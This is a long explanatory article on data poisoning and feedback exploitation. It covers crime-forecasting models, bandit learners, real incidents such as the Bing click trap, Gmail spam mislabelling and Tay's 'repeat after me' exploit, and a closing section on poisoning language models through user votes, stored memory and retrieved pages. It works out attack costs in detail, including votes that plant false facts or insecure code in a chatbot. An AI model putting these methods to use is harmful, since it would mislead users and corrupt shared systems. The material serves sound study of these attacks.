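Updating less often at most doubles the effort the attack takes here, while keeping all past data multiplies it by about 50. For a distant target, the model is vulnerable mainly because its memory is short. A model that updates every second using ten years of data could be much harder to shift that far than one that an analyst refits once a month on the latest month alone.

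Updating also keeps the training data open to new attackers, which the table leaves out. Someone who becomes interested in the robbery formula a year after it was fitted can no longer poison the frozen version, but she could still poison the refitted version next month.

Constant updating gives an attacker more attempts to poison the model. If each refit gave her an independent 5% chance of success, she would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in a year of monthly refits and a 93% chance with weekly ones. Real attempts are not independent, and failed ones may leave evidence, but a model fitted once gives an attacker only one attempt.

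If the department publishes its forecasts, she can work out the parameters again after each refit, see how far her false tips have moved c, and stop when it is low enough. Updating makes her older measurements out of date, which is an advantage over a frozen model against someone who probes slowly, but it helps less against someone who can repeat the measurement after every refit.

Finally, if a model learns from each point immediately, nobody has time to check the point first. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for, say, 24 hours before the detector learns from them, so that the operator can estimate the rate of false alarms. But a delay only helps if the attacker has not already influenced the standard used for the check. The network operators in *ANTIDOTE* had a week to remove suspicious data, but the gradual attack still got through because they judged the data with the latest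 detector, which was already poisoned.

### Telling drift from an attack

Choosing a memory length is hard because the model should forget quickly during real change and slowly during an attack, and the data alone don't show which is happening. To find out, the department would have to look outside the daily counts, for instance by calling some of the people who sent the tips.

One compromise is to freeze a model until a separate program, a drift detector, finds that the data have changed enough to need a refit. This is attractive for malware detection because malware keeps changing, which makes old classifiers less accurate. But a drift detector that learns from data is another possible target. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) investigate evasion and poisoning attacks on such detectors and the malware classifiers they work with, because it was unclear how attacks on a classifier would affect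 the combination. An attacker who could trigger the drift detector might cause a refit just when her poisoned data were in place. If she could instead stop it from detecting drift, the classifier would stay frozen while her malware became less like anything it had learned to recognise.

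## How can an attacker exploit predictions that shape their own future data?

In the poisoning attacks described so far, the attacker had to supply the misleading data herself, and honest data gradually reversed the effect. With feedback exploitation, she may avoid both problems. In predictive policing, for example, a department sends patrols where the forecast is high, and the crimes that officers find there enter the records used for the next forecast. After a few false reports, the department may keep producing misleading data without further help from the attacker.

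### Eight false reports and a permanent patrol

The robbery formula, 2 + 0.7r + 0.1s, gives a forecast of 11 for a district with 10 robberies and 20 tips a week, just below the 12 that triggers extra patrols. An attacker who files eight false robbery reports in one week raises r, the four-week average of recorded robberies, from 10 to 12. This raises the forecast to 12.4, which is enough to trigger the patrols.

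Suppose officers on extra patrol record two robberies a week that no victim would have reported. By the time the false reports drop out of the four-week average, these extra robberies have replaced them. The records then contain 12 robberies every week, the forecast stays at 12.4, and the patrols never end. If the officers found only one extra robbery a week, r would settle at 11, the forecast would fall to 11.7, and the patrols would end.

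An attacker can also use the loop to remove such patrols. If she persuades residents to withhold half their tips for two weeks, the forecast drops below 12, the patrols leave and their finds stop. By the time tips return to normal, r has fallen to 11, and the forecast of 11.7 is too low to bring the patrols back. The formula's parameters never change, so freezing them would not have prevented this.

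### Crimes as aftershocks

PredPol's forecasts come from a model of earthquake aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version they tested with the police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. They divided each area into cells of 150 by 150 metres and estimated the rate of crime in cell n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

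Here μₙ is the cell's background rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of its past crimes. Each crime immediately raises the rate by θω, and the increase then decays at rate ω. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers.

In a cell with a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day, θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, each report adds 0.02 to the predicted rate, so five false reports filed together triple it from 0.05 to 0.15. This increase halves about every seven days, and only 5% of it is left after a month.

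Refitting the model can make some of the effect last longer. In the trials, the police computer sent new reports to the forecasting servers every hour, and at 4 a.m. each day the program re-estimated its parameters from the past 365 days. A false report entered in the evening could therefore affect the next morning's map. For each recorded crime, the refit divides μ by λ at that moment to get the probability that the crime is background rather than an aftershock. For five false reports in quick succession in a cell with no other recent crimes, the probabilities are 1, 0.71, 0.56, 0.45 and 0.38, which add up to about 3.1. The first pass of the refit therefore adds 3.1/365 ≈ 0.0085 to the background rate. This is much less than the initial jump of 0.1, but it lasts until the reports leave the training window a year later.

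A higher predicted rate affects future data only if it changes where officers patrol. Officers in the trials received a map of the 20 highest-ranked cells in their division. In one division, these cells covered 0.38% of the area. If the twentieth cell has a rate of 0.12, the attacked cell stays on the list for about three and a half days. In another division, 75% of the cells on a given day's list were still there 15 days later. This suggests that the list depends largely on long-term background rates, which take many reports to change.

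A burglar can get a cell off the list by filing false reports in other cells, without suppressing any reports. On a list of 20, the cell in eighteenth place drops off once three others overtake it. If five false reports are enough to lift each of those three, the burglar needs 15.

### Two districts in an urn

An aftershock fades unless something renews it, and crimes that patrols find can do so. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this with an urn model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. The urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends its one officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

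Suppose the districts are equally risky and start with 10 balls each. An attacker files five false reports for A, which gives it 15 of 25 balls, or 60%. From then on, A receives, on average, 60% of the patrols and therefore 60% of the finds, so its expected share of the balls stays at 60%.

In a single run of this example, A's long-run share of patrols typically ends about 10 percentage points above or below 60%, because the first few finds strongly influence where the officer goes later. A has an 85% chance of ending with more than half of the patrols, compared with a 50% chance without an attack. Even without an attack, the share would typically end about 11 points away from the correct 50%, so an analyst who noticed that A received too many patrols could not easily tell whether someone had caused it.

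The attacker has to act early, though. If each district already had 500 balls, her five reports would raise A's share only to 50.2%. Old data no longer gives this protection if the model forgets it quickly. Ensign and colleagues also consider an urn from which each ball disappears with a fixed probability every day, as old crimes drop out of a training window. If the districts are equally risky and balls are added only when the officer finds crime, one colour eventually dies out. It can't come back because the officer never visits that district again. The chance that A's colour survives equals its share after the attack, 60%.

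Reports from victims do not depend on where the officer goes. If the next 1,000 balls come from these reports and are split evenly between the districts, A's share falls from 60% to about 50.2% (515/1,025).

Most police departments record both crimes that victims report and crimes that officers find, and the finds can make the data look better than they are. Suppose that victims report 50 crimes a month in each of two districts, A and B, that officers find another 100 in total, and that an attacker files ten false reports a month for A. If the finds were split evenly, A would have 110 of the 210 monthly records, or 52.4%. But officers divide their time according to each district's current share of the records, so the finds reproduce the imbalance in the reports. In the long run, A's share is 60/110, or 54.5%, the same as it would be without any finds, even though the finds almost double the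 number of records.

### If one district has more crime

Real districts are rarely equally risky. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and the model counts only these finds, the share of patrols that go to B approaches 100%. This implies that no fixed number of false reports for A can prevent that outcome.

However, the long-run outcome may be too far away to matter. If both districts start with 10 balls and every draw gives its average result, it takes about 1,400 finds for B to reach a 60% share, and hundreds of billions to reach 90%. After five false reports for A, B would need about 1,700 finds to catch up. An officer who finds a crime on roughly one visit in ten would take more than 40 years to make 1,700 finds.

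Forgetting old data speeds this up. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. They started the urn with the areas' historical records, 609 and 379 incidents, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged to sending every patrol to the first area. Counting reported incidents and those found by patrols equally made the error much smaller. In that case, the paper's formula gives the first area a long-run share of about 60%.

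### Discounting what patrols find

The urn model's predictions are skewed because it counts discovered crimes as if officers had searched every district equally. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often officers visit a district. If officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the department ignores 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. The remaining crimes are proportional to the actual crime rates, because the share of days multiplied by the share of crimes kept is the same in both districts (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9).

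After the five false reports, the department would keep 40% of the finds in A and 60% of those in B. If crime rates are equal, this adds the same number of balls of each colour, so new finds dilute the false reports just as victims' reports do. The department would discard 52% of its finds, or 82% if it patrolled A 90% of the time. It could instead keep every find but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

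The researchers also tried the correction on an implementation of PredPol, which they refitted each simulated day on the previous 180 days of data. In 300 one-year simulations, the uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right shares. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the right shares. The correction only filters the inputs, so a department could use it without access to the program's code.

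Ensign and colleagues' solution offers less protection against an attacker who keeps filing false reports, because it filters only the crimes that officers find. The department still counts all reports from the public in full, including the false ones. The researchers also assume that both public reports and officers' findings reflect the true crime rates, and warn that their solution may fail if this assumption is wrong.

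### Do patrols find crimes or prevent them?

The loop is strongest for offences that police discover themselves. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on such an offence in 2016. They used Oakland's drug crime data for 2010, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. The Markup reports that the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if patrols followed the forecasts and the crimes they discovered were added to the data. According to Ensign and colleagues, the forecasts moved far from the true crime rate and kept sending police to the same places.

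PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crimes. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, a company spokesman explains that officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Los Angeles trials covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police presumably learn about mostly from victims. Patrols would add few records of these crimes, so the feedback loop should be weaker.

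The feedback could even run in the opposite direction. Mohler and colleagues found that patrols based on the model's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. If patrols prevent burglaries, a cell that receives them because of false reports will have fewer real reports, and its forecast will fall sooner. In one division, 4.7% of crimes happened in the forecast cells on days when officers did not receive the forecast, and 3.9% on days when they did. This difference is consistent with patrols preventing crime, but it is small enough to be chance. The model takes no account of where officers have been, so it cannot correct for feedback in either direction.

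An attacker can therefore expect the feedback loop to help her most with drug offences and similar crimes. With burglary, she would probably have to keep filing reports.

### Who distorted police records, and why

Police records are often wrong even when no outside attacker has tampered with them. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for police misconduct. In nine of them, the forecasting systems had access to records from the period of misconduct.

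The clearest evidence of deliberate manipulation comes from New York. In a survey, more than a hundred retired police captains and higher-ranking officers said that pressure to show crime falling every year had led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Precinct commanders had gone to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, so that the number of recorded serious crimes would stay low. Other officers planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses.

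| Distortion | Who caused it | Deliberate? | Evidence that it reached a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims in New York persuaded not to file complaints | Precinct commanders | Yes, to make crime appear to fall | None reported |
| Planted drugs and false records in New York | Officers | Yes, to meet quotas | None reported |
| 14,000 serious assaults in Los Angeles recorded as minor offences, 2005–2012 | The police department | Not established; Richardson and colleagues call it an error | None, although the department was already working with PredPol |
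| Unlawful stops and biased policing in Chicago | Officers | The conduct was, but not to mislead a forecast | Strong: a risk list used arrest records |
| Crimes that victims never report | Residents | A choice, but not to mislead a forecast | Likely wherever a forecast uses reported crime |

The Los Angeles assaults would not have affected the trials by Mohler and colleagues, because those forecasts used only data on burglaries and thefts.

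The Chicago list shows how a loop could form around people instead of places. It scored 398,684 people, partly on their previous arrests. Richardson and colleagues cite a study by the research organisation RAND in which people on the list were 50% more likely than similar people to have a recorded street stop in the following year. If such a stop led to an arrest for violence, weapons or drugs, the arrest could raise the person's later score.

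Nobody in the table appears to have acted to change a forecast, so none is an attacker in the sense used here. The New York commanders come closest, because they chose what to record to influence a statistic. Once a department uses that statistic to assign patrols, those recording choices also affect where officers patrol. New York's police signed a contract for a forecasting system in 2015, and according to Richardson and colleagues, neither the department nor its vendor had explained how it would deal with the manipulated records.

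Unequal reporting can arise without misconduct by anyone. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) notes that a crime enters the data only if someone reports it and the police record it. It cites research on Kensington, where middle-class residents were likely to report crimes and have them recorded. Police tended to reject reports from the white working class, and racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. Police conduct can also discourage reporting. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the US Department of Justice found that the sheriff's practices had made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward.

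Suppose that two districts have 100 burglaries each, but residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other. A model trained on these reports would predict twice as many burglaries in the first, even if patrols never found anything. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) cites a paper on this problem by Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021). Low reporting also makes a district easier to attack. Ten false reports raise the recorded total by 17% in the first district and by 33% in the second.

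Analysts can look for such distortions by comparing a district's records with those of similar districts, as *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes. The paper cautions that an unusual reporting profile does not show how much crime is missing or what caused the difference. It also would not show whether someone had filed false reports.

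### Untested on crime forecasters

Published experiments that attack crime forecasters with false reports are hard to find, though some may exist. Most poisoning research has used other kinds of data. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, tested their attacks on models for health care, loans and house prices.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a study of Baltimore, suggests that several days of high crime in different neighbourhoods could reverse the direction of a predictive policing system's racial bias. This is speculation about longer simulations, not a result. False crime reports might make such days appear in the data.

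A more distant comparison is the method in *Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System* (2009), which forecasts which internet addresses will attack which computer networks. It learns from logs that many networks submit and that the operators cannot all check. The researchers added fake reports equal to 1% to 15% of the total. They argue that scattered fake reports are unlikely to affect the part of the method that looks for networks with similar attackers, because the reports would have to name the same source at about the same time to do so. The aftershock model has no comparable safeguard, since a single false report raises the rate in its cell regardless of what happens elsewhere.

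Without an experiment on a real system, it is hard to know how many false burglary reports the police would accept before becoming suspicious.

### Altering what a learner sees

An attack takes much less effort if the attacker can alter the results of the model's own choices. For example, in the urn with two equally risky districts and 10 balls each, a corrupt records clerk who wants all patrols to go to A could delete the record of every crime that officers find in B. The table shows how many deletions he needs on average.

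| Share of patrols still going to B | Finds recorded in A | Finds deleted in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 22 |
| 1% | 980 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 9,980 | 70 |

Each tenfold reduction in B's share requires only about two dozen more deletions, because officers go to B less often and so find less there for the clerk to delete. The attack would fail if victims in B reported crimes, unless someone also persuaded them not to file reports, as commanders did in New York.

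Many websites learn in a similar way. A news site that shows each visitor one article finds out whether the visitor clicks on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines, and call each option an arm. A simple method, ε-greedy, usually chooses the arm with the best average result so far, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Another, UCB, adds a bonus to the averages of arms it has tried less often.

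Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who sees which arm the learner chose and what the result was, and can lower the result before the learner receives it. She wants the learner to choose an inferior arm nearly every time. If she knew the true averages, she could simply lower every result from a better arm by slightly more than its advantage. She doesn't know them, so she uses the results she has seen and leaves a margin for chance. Against ε-greedy, she lowers the other arm's result just enough that

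average of the other arm ≤ average of the target arm − 2β

where β is a margin that shrinks as the learner tries the target more often. The learner then chooses the target whenever it goes by the averages, and tries the other arm only in its random experiments.

If ε falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of the current round, these experiments become ever rarer. For two arms, the total amount by which the attacker must change the results over T rounds grows roughly like

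Δ × log T + σ × √(log T)

Here Δ is the better arm's true advantage and σ measures the random variation in the results. Increasing the number of rounds from 10,000 to 100 million doubles log T, so it at most roughly doubles the cost.

In a simulation with ε = 1/t, the learner chose the inferior arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. Against UCB, the attacker made the learner choose the inferior arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without an attack. Most of the total change to the rewards came near the beginning, when she had to lower the better arm's average. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that no attack on UCB can succeed with a much smaller total change than the attack it proposes, whose total also grows very slowly. It suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit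 than methods that choose partly at random, such as ε-greedy.

Jun and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters the results a learner receives could show readers from one political camp only certain articles, or steer patients in a clinical trial towards a particular treatment. But the attacker has to intercept the results before they reach the learner, which usually requires inside access. The attack also assumes that a result can be changed by any amount. This isn't true of clicks, which either happen or don't, and the researchers say that such yes-or-no results need a separate analysis.

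Someone with a few fake accounts has much less power. She can load pages without clicking, which lowers the average for whatever article the site shows her, but she can't erase other people's clicks. She could instead click on the article she wants to promote. Jun and colleagues note that raising the target's results this way takes an amount of manipulation proportional to the number of rounds, because a successful attack makes the site show the target almost every time.

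## Has this been done to systems in use?

Experiments that attack crime forecasters are hard to find, but people have fed false data to search engines, a spam filter, a traffic map and a chatbot while the public was using them. Press accounts tend to describe all of these cases as tricking or teaching an AI, which hides the difference between poisoning and evasion, but an error that continues after the false data stops suggests poisoning.

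### Google's invented queries

In May 2010, Google noticed that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was returning suspiciously good results for rare misspellings. When people searched for "torsoraphy", Google corrected it to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and listed the Wikipedia page about it first. Bing listed the same page first without correcting the spelling. Google suspected that Bing was watching what people did on Google, and set a trap. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* describes the trap.

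Google made up about 100 queries that hardly anyone would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and forced an unrelated page to the top of its own results for each. Starting on 17 December, about 20 engineers ran the queries on laptops at home, using Internet Explorer with Bing's toolbar switched on, and clicked on the top results. By 31 December, Bing had begun to show the planted pages for some of the same queries. Google counted 7 to 9 such queries, depending on when it checked.

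This was data poisoning, even though Google only wanted to expose a rival. The engineers supplied clicks, and Bing stored a connection between a query and a page. It then showed the page to anyone who typed the query. Some of the planted results were still there when the article appeared on 1 February. They had therefore lasted at least a month, though the engineers may have kept clicking. The evidence is unusually good because the queries had returned nothing or a few poor matches on either search engine before the test, the journalist saw the planted results himself, and Microsoft did not deny that Bing learned from clicks.

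Microsoft objected to the word "copying". In Bing's *Setting the record straight* (2011), senior vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that Bing copied no competitor's results, that click data were one of more than a thousand inputs to its ranking, and that Google had carried out a "honeypot" attack, a type of click fraud. In a follow-up interview with Search Engine Land, Microsoft explained that the address of a search page often contains the query, so Bing could treat the next page a user opened as a possible answer. Bing did this for searches on many websites, and Microsoft said it had no separate signal for Google. If so, an outsider could presumably have left the same trace without Google's help by searching for an invented word and opening a page of her choice.

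Microsoft said the success rate was low because click data sometimes weren't reliable enough for Bing to use, even when it had no other evidence. For a popular search such as "movies", Bing also had links, the text of the pages and clicks on its own results. Google tested no popular searches, so its experiment doesn't show how many false clicks it would take to change the results of one. The invented queries are more like "zorvex", the word that only the attacker used in the spam example, because there are no honest data to outweigh the false data. An attacker who wanted visitors would need a query rare enough to control but common enough to be worth the effort, perhaps the misspelled name of an illness. Microsoft said it would keep using the clicks unless they made its results worse.

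### Spam reported as good mail

Gmail users can tell the filter that a message in their spam folder is not spam. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Google's Elie Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as not spam to skew the filter. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

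This is also data poisoning, but it is more powerful than the attacks on SpamBayes because an attacker who controls the labels can both get good mail blocked and get spam delivered. In the SpamBayes attacks, every poisoned message was labeled "spam", so the attacker could get good mail blocked but had no direct way to get spam delivered.

Suppose a filter that scores words like SpamBayes has 1,000 good messages and 1,000 spam messages, and 100 of the spam messages advertise a certain pill. No good message mentions it, so its score is 1, ignoring the adjustment for rare words. The spammer then uses her own accounts to report 50 of the 100 messages as good. The pill now occurs in 50 of 950 spam messages and 50 of 1,050 good ones, and its score becomes

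(50/950) / (50/950 + 50/1,050) = 0.525

which is close to neutral. Each false report counts twice, because it takes the word out of one pile and puts it into the other.

Gmail's filter is much harder to shift than this. According to Bursztein, it combines a large linear classifier, a neural network, a system that tracks senders' reputations, and other components. He calls the four campaigns attempts and doesn't give the number of accounts involved or any change in the filter's error rate. Because his account comes from the company under attack, it is good evidence that spammers try to poison the filter, but it is not evidence that they succeed.

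Bursztein also describes "feedback weaponization", in which attackers abuse ratings or complaints to harm someone else. In 2017, for example, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. The attackers supplied all the false ratings themselves, so this was not feedback exploitation as defined here. It would count as data poisoning if the stores' ranking models learned from the ratings. If a store only sorted apps by their average rating, the attack was closer to evasion, because it changed an input to a fixed rule.

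### Suggestions for sale

Search engines suggest ways to complete a query as someone types it, based partly on what other people have searched for. Wang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Game of Missuggestions*, studied companies that manipulate these suggestions by adding fake queries to the search logs. A customer might pay to have a product's name appear whenever someone types a related term.

The researchers also built a tool to look for manipulated suggestions on a large scale. It found that about one in 200 Google suggestions was manipulated, according to *Some Browser AutoComplete Search Results May Be Polluted*. The tool has to be very accurate for this figure to mean much, because wrongly flagging one legitimate suggestion in 200 would produce the same rate with no manipulation. But there is separate evidence of manipulation, since the researchers identified several companies selling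 it. The figure also doesn't show how often people see manipulated suggestions, because one that appears only after an obscure query counts as much as one that appears after "movies".

The company usually poisons the suggestion and then manipulates the search results that people reach by choosing it. Some of those results lead to misleading websites or malware. Wang and colleagues note that both promotion companies and criminals use such services.

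Poisoning the suggestion could also start a feedback loop, in which real people choose the suggestion and their searches enter the log as further evidence that the term is popular. This helps the attacker less if many people would have typed the term anyway. The economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz found that people asked Google "are Jews evil" about 10% less often in the year after it removed that suggestion than in the year before. If the removal caused the whole decline, the suggestion had been responsible for only about a tenth of those searches. For an unknown company's name, nearly all the real searches might come from the suggestion, and the attacker could then stop paying for many of the fake ones.

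This makes suggestion manipulation the clearest case of poisoning as a business. Fake queries cost little, the customer can check the result by typing a few letters, and a successful suggestion reaches people who have never heard of the attacker. The Mexico City forecast also used search queries, but nobody would earn money directly by changing how often people there appeared to search for "robo".

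### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In early 2020, the German artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart through Berlin with 99 phones in it, all using Google Maps for navigation. Maps estimates traffic from the number and speed of the phones on a street, so it registered the slow-moving cart as a traffic jam and turned the street from green to red on the map.

The trick worked only under certain conditions. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), each phone had its own SIM card, and Maps showed no jam when the cart stood still. Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* adds that Weckert had to walk up and down the same street, and that the jam disappeared when another vehicle using Maps drove past.

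This last detail suggests that Maps did not simply average the speeds. With 99 phones moving at 4 km/h and one car at 30 km/h, the average is

(99 × 4 + 30) / 100 = 4.26 km/h

which still looks like a bad jam. Maps may have treated a single fast vehicle as proof that the road was clear. That would be sensible, because a real jam holds up everyone, and it meant that one honest user could outweigh 99 false ones.

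Weckert's attack was evasion, like the ten false tips that brought patrols to a district for a week. He changed the inputs, and the map showed what he wanted for as long as he kept changing them. There is no sign that this had a lasting effect on Maps. If Google used that day's data to predict normal traffic at other times, the data from a few passes with a handcart would have been a tiny part of the record.

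A longer attack might also have involved feedback exploitation. Maps steers drivers away from streets that it marks as jammed, and those drivers' phones would show that the street is clear. 9to5Google reported that the stunt would cause such detours, but nobody seems to have measured whether any driver took one. Detours might have kept Maps from getting this phone data on a quiet street, but on a busy one a car would soon have come past anyway.

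Most of the evidence comes from Weckert himself. NDTV pointed out at the time that he could have faked the video. Android Authority later visited him to check, and he confirmed that he had used 99 phones with 99 Google accounts. His story is plausible, partly because Maps had already made the same error without an attacker. Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration in Berlin, where Maps mistook the crowd for a traffic jam.

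### What Tay learned

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is probably the most famous case, but the evidence that anyone poisoned it is weak. Microsoft said that Tay would get smarter by talking to people. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it soon posted similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then. The Verge looked through them for *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) and found that many of the worst were copies. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay repeated whatever came next. Despite the headline, this requires no learning. The user chose an input that produced the output she wanted, so this is evasion if copying a sentence counts as a prediction. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft had built in this function or Tay had learned it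 from its users.

Some offensive replies came without such a command. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Journalists cited this reply as evidence that Tay was learning from the abuse, but it does not show what produced the answer. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) argued that the sentence looked like the output of a program that draws on a large collection of text and combines related words badly. If that is right, Tay might have given the same answer before anyone abused it.

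flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post by a security writer, goes further and argues that users exploited the repeat function rather than changing Tay's views. It calls the Gervais reply a stretch as evidence of learning, given that journalists had almost 100,000 tweets to choose from. Tay's statements about feminism also don't suggest that the abuse had moved it steadily in one direction. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also said that it loved feminism.

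None of this rules out some poisoning. Microsoft described Tay as learning from conversations, and said while Tay was offline that some of its inappropriate replies came about "as it learns". In its later apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. That description fits the repeat function at least as well as gradual teaching. To show that Tay had learned, someone would have had to ask it the same harmless questions from an uninvolved account before and after the abuse. Quartz concluded at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned, and this still seems right. Microsoft also ended the experiment so quickly that nobody can say how long any learned behaviour would have lasted.

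### Why so few cases are public

Two of these five cases involve successful poisoning, one involves attempted poisoning, and two are mostly or entirely evasion. All are at least six years old. Such a short list doesn't show that poisoning is rare, because several things keep it out of the public record.

Successful poisoning looks like ordinary error. The crowd at the demonstration and the phones in the handcart both made Google Maps show a street as congested. Google Flu Trends was wrong for two years, apparently without an attacker. Before Google set its trap, it had noticed that Bing's top ten results were becoming more like its own, and took this as a sign of heavier copying. Microsoft attributed the change to a new ranking algorithm introduced that month. Google could not have settled the matter by comparing more ordinary searches, because two good search engines should often agree,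 so it needed queries whose results Bing could only have got from Google.

A police department would usually have no such test to tell poisoned tips from drift. An attacker who made only small changes could succeed without anyone calling the result an attack.

The people behind the best-known cases also wanted an audience. Google briefed a journalist and wanted the story out before a Bing event. Weckert put his video online, and Tay's abusers were performing on Twitter. A spammer who had shifted Gmail's filter would want to keep it secret so that Google would not shift it back. Famous cases are therefore a poor sample and probably overrepresent pranks and demonstrations.

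Companies also have reasons to stay silent. When Search Engine Land asked about the click data, Microsoft's Stefan Weitz replied that his company, like others in the industry, would not go into detail about how it ranked pages. Bursztein is more open than most, but he advises companies to give attackers as little feedback as possible. Announcing that one of the four campaigns had worked would show spammers which method to repeat. A bank or antivirus company that disclosed that its model had learned from false data would help attackers in the same way, and might lose customers too.

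Evasion may also be easier than corrupting the training data. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against all the common antivirus programs, and others that repackage a file until the programs no longer detect it, with a warranty. One spammer found that if an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. He filled an invisible first copy with the names of reputable websites so that the filter would rate the message as trustworthy. He needed no control over the training data and did not have to wait for the model to be refitted.

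Someone who poisons the filter instead needs many accounts, and any success may help competing spammers whose messages resemble hers. This fits Bursztein's attribution of the mass reports to the most advanced groups, which send enough spam to profit even if others benefit too. The accounts are not hard to get. Websites limit how much each account or internet address can do, so a busy black market sells both, and buyers can use the same ones for probing, evasion or poisoning.

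These sources don't establish an overall rate. One in 200 is the rate for a single product in one study, and four campaigns in a few months is a count of attempts against one of the world's most attractive targets for spammers. Bursztein says that mass mislabelling is the most common type of poisoning he sees, but not how often he sees poisoning compared with evasion. The incentives to poison a police forecast are probably weaker than those for Gmail, but a small department has nobody like Bursztein watching for it.

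## Can users corrupt language models that learn from them?

It is still unclear whether Tay learned anything from the people who abused it. Today's chatbots and assistants do change after release, in three main ways. The provider may retrain the model's weights (its parameters) on users' votes and other reactions. The assistant may store notes about a user or records of earlier tasks and read them in later sessions. It may also search for documents and base its answers on what it finds.

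| What changes | Who can write to it | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any user whose feedback the provider trains on | Everyone who uses the model | The provider restores an earlier version or retrains without the bad feedback |
| Stored memory | The user, and anyone whose text the assistant reads while working for her | Usually one user, but everyone if users share a memory | Someone deletes the bad entry and any entries derived from it |
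| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can publish a page that the search finds | People whose questions bring up the page | The search service or the provider blocks the page |

Attacks on weights or stored memory are data poisoning. A model that only retrieves documents stays frozen while its inputs change, so planting pages for it to retrieve is closer to evasion, although researchers often call this poisoning too. Planting pages becomes data poisoning if a developer later trains a model on them.

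### Votes that plant a false fact

Many chatbots let users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could use these votes to plant false knowledge in a model that everyone uses. The attacker chooses the question and the vote, but the model writes the answer, so she can't submit a false statement directly as training data. She asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and rewards the false one when it appears.

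The random choice makes her votes more effective. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p. She can then reward it in a share p of her attempts. In a simple model of training, each reward shifts the model in proportion to 1 − p, because an answer that the model always gives cannot become any more likely. The expected effect of one attempt is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

This is about 0.01 if p is 1%, and 0.25 if p is 50%. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to choose at random, it gave the false answer 43% of the time, but they did not train GPT-5. They did all their training in the laboratory, mainly on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A program assigned the votes.

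The standard training set had 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The table shows how often the trained model chose the attacker's answer from two options, and how often it gave that answer to an open question.

| What the attacker planted | Two choices, before | Two choices, after | Open question, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal called a "wag" | 5% | 65% | No effect |
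| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No effect |
| Code that skips a security check | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

People usually ask chatbots open questions, so the last column matters most. Neither kind of false fact had any effect on open questions, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time, but few attackers could supply half of a provider's feedback. The insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the model could already write it and only had to become more likely to do so.

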